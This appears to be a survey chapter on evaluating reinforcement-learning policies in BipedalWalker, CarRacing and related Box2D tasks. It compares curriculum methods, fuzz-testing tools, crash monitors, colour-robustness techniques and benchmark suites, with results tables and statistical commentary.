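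For the main test, Liu and Chen trained five PPO policies per method for 20,000 updates. They tested each policy once on each of 128 terrains per class, using six classes: the normal version (Basic), Hardcore, and the four single-obstacle classes. The table gives average returns with standard errors over the five runs.

| Class | PATH | ACCEL | PLR | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 321.6 ± 1.1 | 312.5 ± 4.9 | 311.5 ± 2.2 | 265.2 ± 27.2 |
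| Hardcore | 240.5 ± 9.0 | 183.6 ± 10.1 | 81.8 ± 11.0 | 31.5 ± 10.1 |
| Roughness | 266.9 ± 5.2 | 230.6 ± 14.5 | 123.5 ± 16.1 | 66.8 ± 20.9 |
| Pits | 229.6 ± 21.8 | 39.1 ± 12.0 | 38.1 ± 7.3 | 21.5 ± 8.1 |
| Stairs | 177.6 ± 23.7 | 53.7 ± 11.9 | 44.2 ± 5.1 | 37.5 ± 7.6 |
| Stumps | 238.9 ± 15.7 | 93.4 ± 31.7 | 19.5 ± 8.0 | −19.9 ± 8.0 |
| Average | 245.8 | 152.2 | 103.1 | 67.1 |

PATH has the highest return in every class, but its lead over ACCEL isn't equally certain in all of them. On Basic, the lead of 9 points is 1.8 times its standard error and could be chance. On Roughness it is 2.4 times its standard error, which with five runs per method falls just short of the usual 5% significance level. In the other four classes the lead is more than four times its standard error, and it is largest on pits, at about 190 points. (The published error bars on the overall averages match the spread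 between classes, not between training runs, so they can't be used to judge the overall lead.)

PATH may lead ACCEL partly because it learns faster. In Parker-Holder and colleagues' own tests, ACCEL reached 236 on Hardcore and 249 on Roughness after 30,000 updates, not far from PATH's scores after 20,000. ACCEL was still well behind on pits (133), stairs (92) and stumps (189).

PATH's average on Hardcore is also below the solved threshold of 300, and below the 292 that Song and Schneider report for plain SAC. Their SAC policies trained for 35 million steps, whereas 20,000 PPO updates use about 640 million. The studies' setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but the learning algorithm may matter as much on Hardcore as the choice of courses. Liu and Chen used PPO throughout, which makes the comparison between course-selection methods fair but does not show how much PATH would add to SAC.

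### When training and test courses share a generator

The test courses behind these results aren't very new. They use new seeds, but their parameters all lie within the range available in training. A walker that has practised on pits of many widths may have met pits about 5 wide before. Hardcore is not an entirely independent test either, because Parker-Holder and colleagues used it to choose PPO's settings, and Liu and Chen adopted those settings. This affects all the PPO methods alike, so it is more likely to raise their scores than to change their ranking.

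Liu and Chen also tested each method on 1,000 terrains drawn at random from the full parameter range, where many courses are impossible, and on 1,000 from an easier part of it, with pits up to 6 wide and stumps up to 3 high. The table shows the share of terrains each method solved, where solving a terrain means earning a return of at least 230.

| Method | Full range | Manageable range |
|---|---|---|
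| PATH | 11% | 54.5% |
| ACCEL | 4% | 27.7% |
| PLR | 2% | 9.6% |
| Domain randomisation | 1% | 4.3% |

These results make it unlikely that PATH suits only the six chosen classes. The objection about the generator remains, because the same generator produced all 2,000 terrains.

Liu and Chen also tested how much PATH depends on a correct order of difficulty. They replaced some of the steps to a harder neighbour with jumps to a random course, and trained for 10,000 updates. With 30% random jumps, the average return over the test classes fell from 198 to 168, still above ACCEL's 142. With 50%, it fell to 139, about level with ACCEL. PATH can therefore tolerate a fairly inaccurate graph, but the test courses again contained the same obstacles as the training courses.

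Liu and Chen's maze results are more relevant in one respect, because the policies were trained on randomly generated mazes but tested on ten that people had designed. Policies trained with PATH succeeded in 98% of attempts and those trained with ACCEL in 84%, so at least in this task, practice on generated courses transferred to courses from another source. On Leaper, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, PATH solved 66% of new levels and domain randomisation 57%, but the difference is well within the error bars.

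For BipedalWalker itself, the closest thing to an answer is an experiment with ACCEL. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten policies on courses with stumps, pits and rough ground but no stairs, and then tested them on stairs as well. The policies solved 73% of the rough courses, 61% of the pits and 44% of the stumps, but only 12% of the stairs. PLR managed 2% on the stairs. ACCEL's walkers had learned something that carried over to a new kind of obstacle, but not nearly enough to walk reliably. (Stairs may also be harder in themselves, since PATH scored lowest on them even after training with them.)

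A natural next step would be to repeat this experiment with PATH, leaving out each kind of obstacle in turn. Hand-built courses would test the walker on terrain that the generator didn't produce. Neither would test a change in the robot itself, because PATH's and ACCEL's walkers always had the same motors, sensors and ground friction. Weakening one motor of a finished PATH walker, as Song and Schneider did during training, would take little computation and would test whether training on difficult ground also prepares the walker for a mechanical fault.

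## Searching for falls in a trained BipedalWalker

A well-trained walker may fall on only one or two in a hundred random courses. Fuzz testing searches for such courses without changing the policy. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. On BipedalWalker, the best method found about 50% more falls than random testing. The other four found fewer, three of them far fewer.

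### How the search works

Fuzz testing comes from software engineering, where testers feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. For a walker, the input is the course:

1. Generate a pool of random courses and run the frozen policy on each.
2. Pick a promising course from the pool and alter it slightly.
3. Run the policy on the altered course. If the robot falls, record the course as a failure.
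4. If it doesn't fall but the run looks promising, add the altered course to the pool.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

The tester only needs to watch the policy act, whereas the gradient attacks on LunarLander required access to the policy's network. The search methods differ mainly in how they select cases to explore further.

MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) introduced, picks courses by sensitivity, meaning how much the return changes when the course changes a little:

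$$\frac{|R(c)-R(c+\Delta)|}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $R(c)$ is the policy's return on course $c$, and $\Delta$ is a small random change. A course with twice the sensitivity is twice as likely to be picked. MDPFuzz then keeps an altered course if the return is lower than on the original, or if the robot passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states. It judges familiarity by estimating the probability density of the whole sequence:

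$$p(s_0)\times\frac{p(s_0,s_1)}{p(s_0)}\times\frac{p(s_1,s_2)}{p(s_1)}\times\cdots$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. Because the task is a Markov decision process, MDPFuzz only has to model single states and pairs of consecutive states, not entire episodes. In 12 hours, it tested a walker on about 6,600 altered courses and found 124 falls.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found several faults in the original code. For instance, about 20% of the alterations to the walker's course changed nothing. They rewrote the program and compared it with random testing and with a simpler version that skips the density estimate. With 5,000 tests each, both versions beat random testing on six of seven tasks, and all three methods tied on the seventh, LunarLander. A guided search should have had an advantage there,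 because only about 0.5% of initial pushes made the policy fail and these pushes were clustered together. The simpler version always found at least as many failures as the full one, and the density estimate more than doubled the running time on most tasks.

CureFuzz looks for variety as well as failures. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, use two small neural networks to recognise unfamiliar states. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to imitate its output on every state the robot visits. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar states, so the average error $i$ over an episode measures novelty. CureFuzz picks each course with a probability proportional to

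$$e^{-\alpha R}+e^{\beta i}+\gamma d$$

where $R$ is the return, $d$ is how far the robot's final state moves when the course changes slightly, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are scaling factors. Courses with low returns, unfamiliar states or unstable outcomes therefore get more attention.

SeqDivFuzz tries to avoid repetitive tests. As Kang and colleagues describe it, a network trained to judge similarity compares the run so far with stored reference runs. A vote among these comparisons determines whether the test stops early.

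The comparison includes two more methods. QDFuzz builds on Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues' *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* and uses an evolutionary algorithm to collect failures that differ in behaviour. G-Model trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce new test inputs.

### The comparison on the walker

Kang and colleagues tested a published walking policy with 690,000 weights, trained with truncated quantile critics, a relative of SAC. Each test input is 15 numbers that describe the course, and the policy fails if the walker falls within 300 steps. It failed on 1.6% of 1,000 random tests. Because 300 steps is less than a fifth of the normal limit, the search does not count later falls. It also does not count walkers that get stuck without falling.

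Every method started from 1,000 courses and had 12 hours on the same hardware. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Tests run | Crashes | Tests per crash | Course clusters | Fall clusters | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 55 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 48,439 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 30 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 77,815 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 18 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 54,275 |
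| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 96 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6,627 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 87 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1,474 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 76 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 119 |

The speed score is the area under the curve of crashes found over time, so early crashes count for more. Two crashes count as different if either the course or the robot's movement differs, so the totals may include thousands of near-identical crashes.

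MDPFuzz found 49% more crashes than random testing with 19% fewer tests, and the lead is about eight times its standard error. QDFuzz needed the fewest tests per crash but ran less than a third as many tests as random testing. The other three methods ran far fewer tests than random testing and needed more tests per crash, so their guidance did not help on this walker, even ignoring the time it took.

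CureFuzz's result may reflect the set-up more than its search. It found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five runs, the same as the number of starting courses, which suggests that something capped the total. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard so many courses from the pool that both ran out within eight hours.

In their own experiment, He and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with 658 falls for CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz. They used the original MDPFuzz, which spent nearly a second on calculations for each test, compared with about a hundredth of a second for CureFuzz. Kang and colleagues used an updated version and describe its guidance as lightweight, which suggests it skips the density estimate. It ran more than 50 times as many tests in 12 hours as Pang and colleagues did in the same time. The ranking of two search methods can therefore depend heavily on how efficiently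 they are programmed.

To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped similar courses and, separately, similar falls. The cluster columns give the number of groups. The grouping method needs at least two clusters, so 2.0 is probably the lowest possible score. SeqDivFuzz found the most varied courses, but its score varied greatly between runs (a standard deviation of about 6), and its falls were all much alike. Random testing produced about as many kinds of fall as QDFuzz, which searches for variety. In the examples that Kang and colleagues examined, one group of robots pitched forward while moving slowly, and another fell backward after failing to regain their footing.

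### Counting only courses that another policy can finish

A fall reveals little about a policy if the course is impossible. Pang and colleagues tried to avoid impossible courses by keeping the first 20 frames flat and adding flat ground between obstacles. Kang and colleagues added a check on the results, counting a crash only if a second walker completed the same course. The second walker was trained separately with SAC and had not failed in 1,000 random tests.

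The check rules out courses that no walker could finish, because one walker has finished the course. This depends on what "complete" means. If a walker only has to avoid falling for 300 steps, one that stops in front of an uncrossable pit would also pass. The check also shows that the tested policy could have done better with the same body and sensors.

However, the check discards any course that can be finished if both walkers fall on it. Both policies learned in the same simulator with related algorithms, so they may well share weaknesses, such as braking too late before a wide pit. The SAC walker didn't fall on random courses, but it could still fall on the harder ones that fuzzing moves towards. The crash totals are therefore best read as lower limits on the number of avoidable falls found. The check would discard fewer real weaknesses if it used several different walkers and counted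 a crash whenever any of them finished the course.

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for a different purpose. It trains a challenger on recordings of the tested policy, then flags every starting condition from which the challenger earns a higher return. This can reveal inefficient behaviour that never ends in a crash. But a challenger trained on the tested policy's own runs may share its weaknesses, so if the challenger doesn't do better, that is weak evidence that the tested policy is close to optimal. The experiments covered five other control tasks, including a two-legged walker simulated in a different physics engine.

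### Simple tasks reward speed

Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, and on CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. A run counts as a crash if the car fails to reach the top in MountainCar, or its destination in CARLA, within 200 steps. A collision in CARLA also counts as a crash.

| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
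| Numbers varied per test | 1 | 15 | 63 |
| Failure rate on random tests | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Random tests in 12 hours | 626,885 | 444,764 | 2,377 |
| Crashes, random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| Crashes, MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Crashes, QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| Crashes, G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |

MDPFuzz's lead over random testing grows from 2% on MountainCar to 49% on BipedalWalker and 85% on CARLA. Kang and colleagues conclude that fast, simple methods suit simple tasks and that guidance matters more in complex ones. The trend is plausible, but MDPFuzz's lead on CARLA is only about twice its standard error because results varied so much between runs. QDFuzz's lead over random testing on CARLA could easily be due to chance.

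G-Model gives clearer evidence that rankings can change. On the walker it found about an eighth as many crashes as random testing, but on CARLA it found 20% more, a lead of more than three standard errors. Much of this reversal comes from the difference in speed between the simulators. Random testing ran about ten walker tests a second, so a tenth of a second of extra calculation per test halves the number of tests. A CARLA test takes about 18 seconds, so the same delay makes almost no difference.

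On a small task, a fixed time limit therefore favors low overhead more than good guidance. Comparing crashes per test removes this effect and makes the rankings on the two tasks more similar. MDPFuzz and QDFuzz take the top two places on both, although G-Model still moves from last place on one to third on the other. Anyone who develops a search method on BipedalWalker should report both measures and include random testing, which earlier studies often left out. MountainCar is less useful for this purpose because only the starting position varies, so a tester could simply try positions at regular intervals.

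The walker also failed often enough for random testing to work well. If a policy fell on only one course in a million, 445,000 random tests would have about a 64% chance of finding no falls. Guided search would be most valuable for such a policy, and comparing the methods on one would be a harder and more informative test.

### Retraining on the discovered falls

Kang and colleagues then retrained the walker on the failures each method had found. They mixed 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 ordinary steps and gave each crash step ten times the weight, so crash steps made up about 53% of the training examples. After 50,000 small updates to the network, they ran all six test methods again for 12 hours. They also tested each retrained policy on the original 1,000 random courses, on which the policy had failed 16 times before retraining.

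| Source of failures | Crashes, same method | Crashes, random testing | Crashes, MDPFuzz | Failures on 1,000 courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | 16 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | 13 |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% | 26 |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | 19 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | 17 |

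Testing a retrained policy only with the method that found the failures it was retrained on can be misleading. By that measure, QDFuzz looks best, with 41.5% fewer crashes, but the policy retrained on its failures crashed more often under random testing and MDPFuzz. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced crashes under all six test methods, by 2% to 80%. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of those failures, which is plausible but hard to confirm, because SeqDivFuzz found very few crashes and the falls were not varied, even though the courses were.

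Retraining also replaced some failures with others. Of the 1,000 courses, the policy retrained on MDPFuzz's failures completed 12 of the 16 that the original policy had failed, but it failed nine that the original had completed, for a total of 13 failures. The net improvement of three could easily be due to chance, and 1,000 courses are too few to rank policies that fail this rarely. G-Model's policy also failed only 13 times, yet it crashed 27.6% more often in the much larger random search.

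Earlier attempts at repair on another task worked better. Pang and colleagues retrained an aircraft collision-avoidance network on failures found by MDPFuzz, and crashes fell from 139 to 29. They labelled each dangerous situation by hand with the correct action. The walker's retraining data combined recordings of falls with ordinary steps from the policy's original training, but did not label the correct action in the situations that led to a fall.

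### Predicting a fall

Researchers can also use failures to train a monitor, a separate program that warns when the robot is about to crash. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on 25-step sequences of observations and actions. The crash examples were the last 25 steps before a fall, and the normal examples came from random points in successful runs. Crash examples made up 30% of the data.

The monitors classified between 93% and 100% of examples correctly, even when the crashes in training and testing came from different search methods. They raised false alarms on at most 5.2% of normal examples, and usually on less than 1%. A monitor trained on crashes from random testing was 93.2% accurate when tested with crashes from CureFuzz, and had a false alarm rate of 0.24%. But crashes made up only 30% of the examples, so these figures imply that it missed about 22% of the crashes.

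The crash examples also cover only the last half-second before the fall, when the robot may already be toppling. High accuracy on these examples doesn't show that a warning would come early enough to help. Training and testing on steps that end one or two seconds before the fall would test that directly.

False alarms add up over a run as well. Suppose the monitor checks 12 separate stretches of 25 steps in each 300-step run, with a false alarm rate of 0.24% per check. About 2.8% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm. Since this walker falls in only 1.6% of random runs, most runs with an alarm would not end in a fall.

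## CarRacing with changed colours, tracks and grip

LunarLander and BipedalWalker give the policy a short list of measurements. CarRacing gives it an image made up of 27,648 numbers (96 by 96 pixels in three colours), and the policy has to find the road in it. Repainting the grass changes thousands of these numbers and can ruin a policy, even though it doesn't affect how the car handles. In one experiment, ordinary PPO policies averaged 554 points on the standard background and 60 on randomly coloured ones.

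### How the task builds and scores a track

Gymnasium user AUnicyclingProgrammer, in *[Bug Report] "CarRacing-v3" Appears to Reset before Completing a Lap*, reproduces most of the task's source code. The track generator places 12 checkpoints around a circle, ten of them at a random distance of 50 to 150 units from the centre. A point then travels from checkpoint to checkpoint in steps of 3.5 units. It turns more sharply the further the next checkpoint lies to one side, up to 0.31 radians (18 degrees) per step. One loop of this path becomes the middle of the road, and each step becomes a tile. If the ends of the loop don't meet, the generator starts again with new checkpoints.

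The tightest possible bend has a radius of about 11 units, on a road 13 units wide. Sharp bends have red and white kerbs. Every track is a distorted circle that the car drives anticlockwise, so a policy can learn to expect more left turns than right ones. Mirroring the tracks would be an easy test of whether the policy relies on this expectation.

With the continuous controls, the policy sets the steering from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the gas and brake from 0 to 1. The discrete controls offer five actions: do nothing, steer right, steer left, gas and brake. A discrete policy therefore can't accelerate or brake while it steers. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because the car has powerful rear-wheel drive and the Farama Foundation advises against accelerating in a turn. (The older code lists left and right in the opposite order, which matters to anyone who perturbs actions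 by number.)

If the car visits $n$ of the $N$ tiles in $T$ frames without leaving the playfield, its return is

$$1000\,\frac{n}{N}-0.1\,T$$

On a track of 280 tiles, each tile is worth about 3.6 points, which equals the penalty for 36 frames. A full lap in 800 frames scores 1000 − 80 = 920. A car that has visited 168 tiles when time runs out scores 600 − 100 = 500. A return of around 500 therefore usually means that the car covered a little over half of the track, not that it completed a slow lap.

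### The built-in colour option

By default, the road is grey and the grass is green. With `domain_randomize` on, the code draws each of the road's three colour channels at random between 0 and 210, out of a maximum of 255. It draws the background colour the same way, then makes patches of grass by raising one background channel by 20.

The two draws are independent, so the road and background sometimes come out almost the same colour. The chance that all three channels differ by less than 20 is

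$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac{190}{210}\right)^2\right)^3\approx 0.006$$

or about one track in 170. A failure on such a track says little about the policy, since a person might not see the road either. The kerbs stay red and white whatever the other colours are, so the option never tests a policy that relies on them.

The option also changes the track that a given seed produces, because the code draws the colours before the track from the same random number generator. To compare standard and changed colours on identical tracks, a researcher can create the task with the option on, reset it once to draw new colours, and then reset it with the chosen seed and `randomize` set to False. The second reset keeps the new colours and produces the standard track for that seed.

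### Learning the same features in every colour

The obvious remedy is to train on many colours. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with a less direct method. Their policy drives only on the standard background, but the program also makes recoloured copies of the images it receives. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(s)-f(\phi(s))\rVert^2$$

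where $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the usual loss of the learning algorithm, $s$ is an image, $\phi(s)$ is a recoloured copy, and $f$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The second term penalises the network for representing the two images differently, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the representations match, the actions match too, because the network chooses its action from that layer.

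They trained PPO with five seeds per method and tested it on colours from the whole range. The table gives average returns with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | Standard background | All colours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard background only | 554 ± 68 | 60 ± 53 |
| With penalty, $\lambda=10$ | 622 ± 81 | 324 ± 51 |
| With penalty, $\lambda=50$ | 640 ± 40 | 553 ± 80 |

With the larger penalty, the policy kept 86% of its return, compared with 11% without a penalty. Ordinary domain randomisation, which trained on a new colour in every episode, failed to produce a policy that could drive. It might have worked with more training or a narrower range of colours. In the same study's pole-balancing experiment, randomised training worked, but it was slower and did worse when the range of colours was larger.

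Slaoui and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the penalty. Suppose that a change of size $d$ in the image changes the policy's action probabilities by at most $Kd$. The discounted returns under two colourings then differ by at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $d$ is the largest difference between the two colourings. A smaller $K$ gives a tighter limit, and the penalty pushes $K$ down. But with a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the fraction is 20,000 times $r_{\max}K$, so the limit is too loose to guarantee anything useful unless $K$ is tiny. The penalty also acts only on images that the policy meets in training. The evidence that it works is the table, not the theorem.

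None of these policies drove very well. Each chosen action lasted five frames, which sped up training but put scores above 900 out of reach. The test colours also came from the same range as the recoloured copies. Both the randomised and the penalised pole-balancing policies did badly on backgrounds darker than any in their training range, so the method protects against changes the researcher anticipated, but not necessarily others.

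### Looking at ten small patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, took a different approach and limited how much of the picture could influence the driving. Their agent cuts the image into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, each described by 147 numbers. It then calculates

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^\top}{\sqrt{147}}\right)$$

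Here $X$ holds one patch per row, and the learned matrices $W_k$ and $W_q$ each reduce a patch to four numbers. Each row of $A$ holds the weights that one patch gives to all the patches, and the softmax makes these weights add up to 1. The agent adds up the weights each patch receives and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. Only the positions of these ten patches, 20 numbers in all, go to a small network with memory, which steers the car.

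Colour can therefore affect the driving only by changing which patches get the most votes. The agent has 3,667 trainable parameters, compared with about 446,000 for the PPO policy in the same study. Picking the top ten patches is not a smooth operation, so ordinary gradient training doesn't work. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm that tried 256 variants at a time, each over 16 episodes.

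They then tested the trained agent on three altered versions of the task, without retraining. The first shifted the brightness of the road and the grass by random amounts. The second covered the left and right edges of the screen with black bars, and the third kept a red blob at a fixed position ahead and to the right of the car. The world model in the table is an earlier method that first learns to compress each image and then drives from the compressed version.

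| Agent | Original | Colours | Bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Ten-patch attention | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

PPO must have driven well in some colours and failed almost completely in others. Its returns in the colour test had a standard deviation of 464, close to the largest possible for scores between about −100 and 930 with that average. The figures come from 100 test episodes with one trained agent per method.

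This colour test was also milder than the one Slaoui and colleagues used. It added the same number to all three channels, so a grey road stayed grey. It also left the kerbs unchanged, and the patches with red and white kerb markings received the most votes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suited an attention-based method, because the objects the agent looks for stayed the same.

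The agent failed under other changes. When a second, fake lane was drawn beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove on that lane. It also failed when a video replaced the grass, and it scored −58 when random noise replaced the grass. Training a new agent in the noise raised the score to 577, but the new agent's ten patches still landed on the noise instead of the road. Selecting a few patches helps only if the road stands out more than everything around it.

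### Shuffling the picture

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, dealt with some of these backgrounds by adding a layer in front of the same kind of agent. The layer cuts four successive greyscale frames into 256 patches. A shared network processes each patch using its pixels, how they changed between frames, and the car's last action, but not the patch's position. The layer then combines the results in weighted sums, which don't depend on the order of their terms, so shuffling the patches leaves the output unchanged.

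The layer has to identify a patch by how it looks and moves, not by its place on the screen. Tang and Ha suspect that this leads the layer to discard irrelevant detail. They trained on the normal background and then replaced the grass with four pictures. For comparison, they combined the ten-patch agent with NetRand, which passes images through randomly weighted layers during training so that the policy relies less on exact colours and textures.

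| Agent | Normal grass | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch attention | 901 | −81 | −57 | −107 | −56 |
| NetRand with attention | 885 | −51 | 709 | 656 | 122 |
| Shuffled input with attention | 801 | 646 | 503 | 661 | 171 |

The shuffled-input agent has the highest average over the four pictures, 495 compared with 359 for NetRand with attention, but its lead comes entirely from the KOF background. NetRand with attention averaged about 50 points more on the other three, though neither method did well on DS. Four pictures are too few to tell which method would do better on another.

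Shuffling had little effect on the agent's performance. It still scored 732 when the patches changed places every 25 steps, or twice a second. However, its score on the normal task is about 100 points lower as a result. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement on new backgrounds comes from the shuffling, since the new layer receives greyscale images and changes between frames, while the original ten-patch agent used single colour images. Training the original agent on the same greyscale frames would separate the effect of shuffling from that of the different input.

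### Driving on Formula 1 circuits

A policy that handles colour changes may still fail on unfamiliar track shapes. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues built copies of 20 real Formula 1 circuits to test this. They trained policies on smooth closed curves, each defined by 12 random control points. The real circuits are too intricate for 12 points to describe, so they are a stronger test than new seeds from the training generator, the only kind of test in most of the BipedalWalker results. They also take longer to finish, so the limit rose from 1,000 steps in training to between 1,500 and 2,500 in testing.

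The main comparison was between random tracks and PLR, the regret-based replay method, in its original and replay-only versions. Two other methods, PAIRED and REPAIRED, used a separate network to design the tracks. PAIRED rewards the designer for tracks on which one driver beats another, and REPAIRED adds replay. Each method had ten training runs, and the table gives average returns over the 20 circuits with standard errors.

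| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Random tracks | 341 ± 22 |
| PLR | 408 ± 12 |
| PLR, learning from replays only | 534 ± 7 |
| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 |
| REPAIRED | 293 ± 18 |
| Ten-patch attention, one run | 477 |

Random tracks have few sharp turns, but occasionally one includes a hairpin or a section that doubles back so that two stretches of road appear in the same image. The policy does worse there than it could, so the estimated regret is high and PLR replays the track. As a result, the policy trains on far more of the bends that are common on real circuits. The replay-only version did better than ordinary PLR although it learned from half as much driving.

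PAIRED failed because its designer could earn its reward more easily by building simple tracks that happened to favour one driver. The other driver became so poor that it could no longer manage the original CarRacing tracks. A large difference between the two drivers' scores is a useful sign of regret only if the better driver is good.

The replay-only policies also beat the ten-patch agent on average, using 40 million simulator steps compared with its 8.2 billion. Results on individual circuits were more even, with each method winning on ten. The ten-patch agent scored 835 on Monaco, where the replay-only policies averaged 486, but −192 on the American circuit, where they averaged 381. One run of the ten-patch agent is not enough to tell whether another would fail on the same circuits.

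Jiang, Dennis and colleagues chose their training settings partly based on results on the Italy, Singapore and Germany circuits, which are also among the 20 test circuits. Excluding those three barely changes the average scores, which become about 525 for the replay-only policies and about 340 for those trained on random tracks.

Even the best of these policies did not complete laps reliably. If the score deducts 0.1 points per frame as usual, an average of 534 means the car visited between 53% and 73% of the tiles on average, depending on how long the episodes lasted. The usual threshold of 900 for solving the task doesn't apply here, since a lap that visits every tile in 1,500 frames scores only 850.

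Researchers still use the circuits as a test. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tested a later version of the track-designing network on them. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) introduced PLR-CENIE, which favours novel tracks as well as those with high estimated regret. A track counts as novel if it leads the policy into situations unlike those it has already met. PLR-CENIE beat or matched every other method in the study, including replay-only PLR and DIPLR, which seeks out tracks that differ from one another. A version that used novelty alone also clearly beat replay-only PLR, so estimated regret may not be the most useful guide for choosing tracks on this task.

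That makes PLR-CENIE the strongest of these methods for unfamiliar circuits, but the study didn't change the road's colour or the car. The colour and background results come from other policies, with different training budgets and different numbers of frames per action, so the scores can't be ranked together. Running the colour and background tests on a policy trained with PLR-CENIE would show whether practice on difficult bends also helps with visual changes, though there is no obvious reason why it should.

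Such a study would take less compute than the original training did. Testing a finished policy on CarRacing takes little compute, but training one can take a lot. One run with random tracks or PLR took about 18 hours on a Tesla V100 GPU, and all the CarRacing experiments in the 2021 circuit study took about 9,600 GPU hours. Tang and Ha's agent trained for ten days on 256 processors, about as much compute as a full POET run on BipedalWalker.

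### Changing the grip

Slaoui and colleagues distinguish visual changes, which should not affect the policy's behaviour, from changes in dynamics, which should. For example, the car should brake earlier on an icy road, but recolouring the road green should not change where it brakes.

CarRacing has no built-in setting for grip, but its code gives every tile a `road_friction` value of 1.0 for the car model to use. Box2D's own friction between touching bodies can't supply the tyres' grip. The Box2D world has no gravity because the view is from above, and the tiles detect the car's wheels without pushing on them. A researcher can lower `road_friction`, but should first check how the car model combines it with the grip on grass. Chen and colleagues' RobustRLlib varies both the friction and the shape of the vehicle.

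The image may contain enough information to detect a change in grip. The strip at the bottom shows the car's true speed and readings from four wheel sensors, so a policy could in principle detect when the wheels spin faster than the car moves. Training only on normal grip does little to encourage this.

### What repainting can't show about outdoor cameras

A recoloured track is still a flat drawing in which each surface has almost the same colour and the edge of the road is sharp and in the right place. Outdoors, a shadow can create a dark edge across the middle of a road, and low sun can hide a real one. A policy that finds edges whatever their colour might pass every recolouring test and then swerve at the shadow of a tree. A camera on a car also faces forward, so hills and other vehicles block part of the view.

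The ten-patch agent's results support this worry. It scored 866 when the brightness of the road and grass changed, but the same design scored below zero on all four picture backgrounds. The agent also followed the fake lane, which is the closest of these tests to a misleading shadow or an old road marking. These results show that success with new colours is a poor guide to success with new textures and edges, but the changes were all simulated, so they don't measure how often a real camera would cause such errors.

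Slaoui and colleagues cite earlier robotics work in which policies moved from simulation to the real world without any real training images. Those simulations varied lighting, textures and camera position as well as colours, a much wider range than CarRacing's built-in option offers.

Outdoors, appearance and grip also change together. A wet road looks darker and is more slippery, so its colour is a useful warning. A policy trained to represent light and dark roads identically would lose that warning. A researcher could test this in CarRacing with little compute by making the dark tiles slippery and comparing policies trained with and without the colour penalty.

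## Benchmark suites that include the Box2D tasks

CarRacing has no built-in setting for grip, so anyone who wants an icy track has to edit the code. The developers of a benchmark suite make such changes once so that other researchers can run the same tests. Three suites include Box2D tasks. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) turns physical constants such as gravity into named features that users can set. Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, adds disturbances to observations, actions and rewards. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, includes ready-made robust training methods and has by far the most results of the three.

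| Task | CARL | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib's main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 16 features | observation, action, reward | gravity, engine power, wind (continuous variant only) |
| BipedalWalker | 20 features | observation, action, reward | – |
| CarRacing | 29 vehicles | observation, action, reward | vehicle shape, actuator strength, road friction |

### Physical settings as named features

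Benjamins and colleagues call the settings of a task its context. A context normally stays the same for a whole episode, unlike the observation, which changes at every step. AutoML's *CARL Box 2D Environments* gives a default and bounds for each feature, for example:

| Feature | Default | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, vertical gravity | −10 | −20 to −0.01 |
| LunarLander, sideways gravity | 0 | −20 to 20 |
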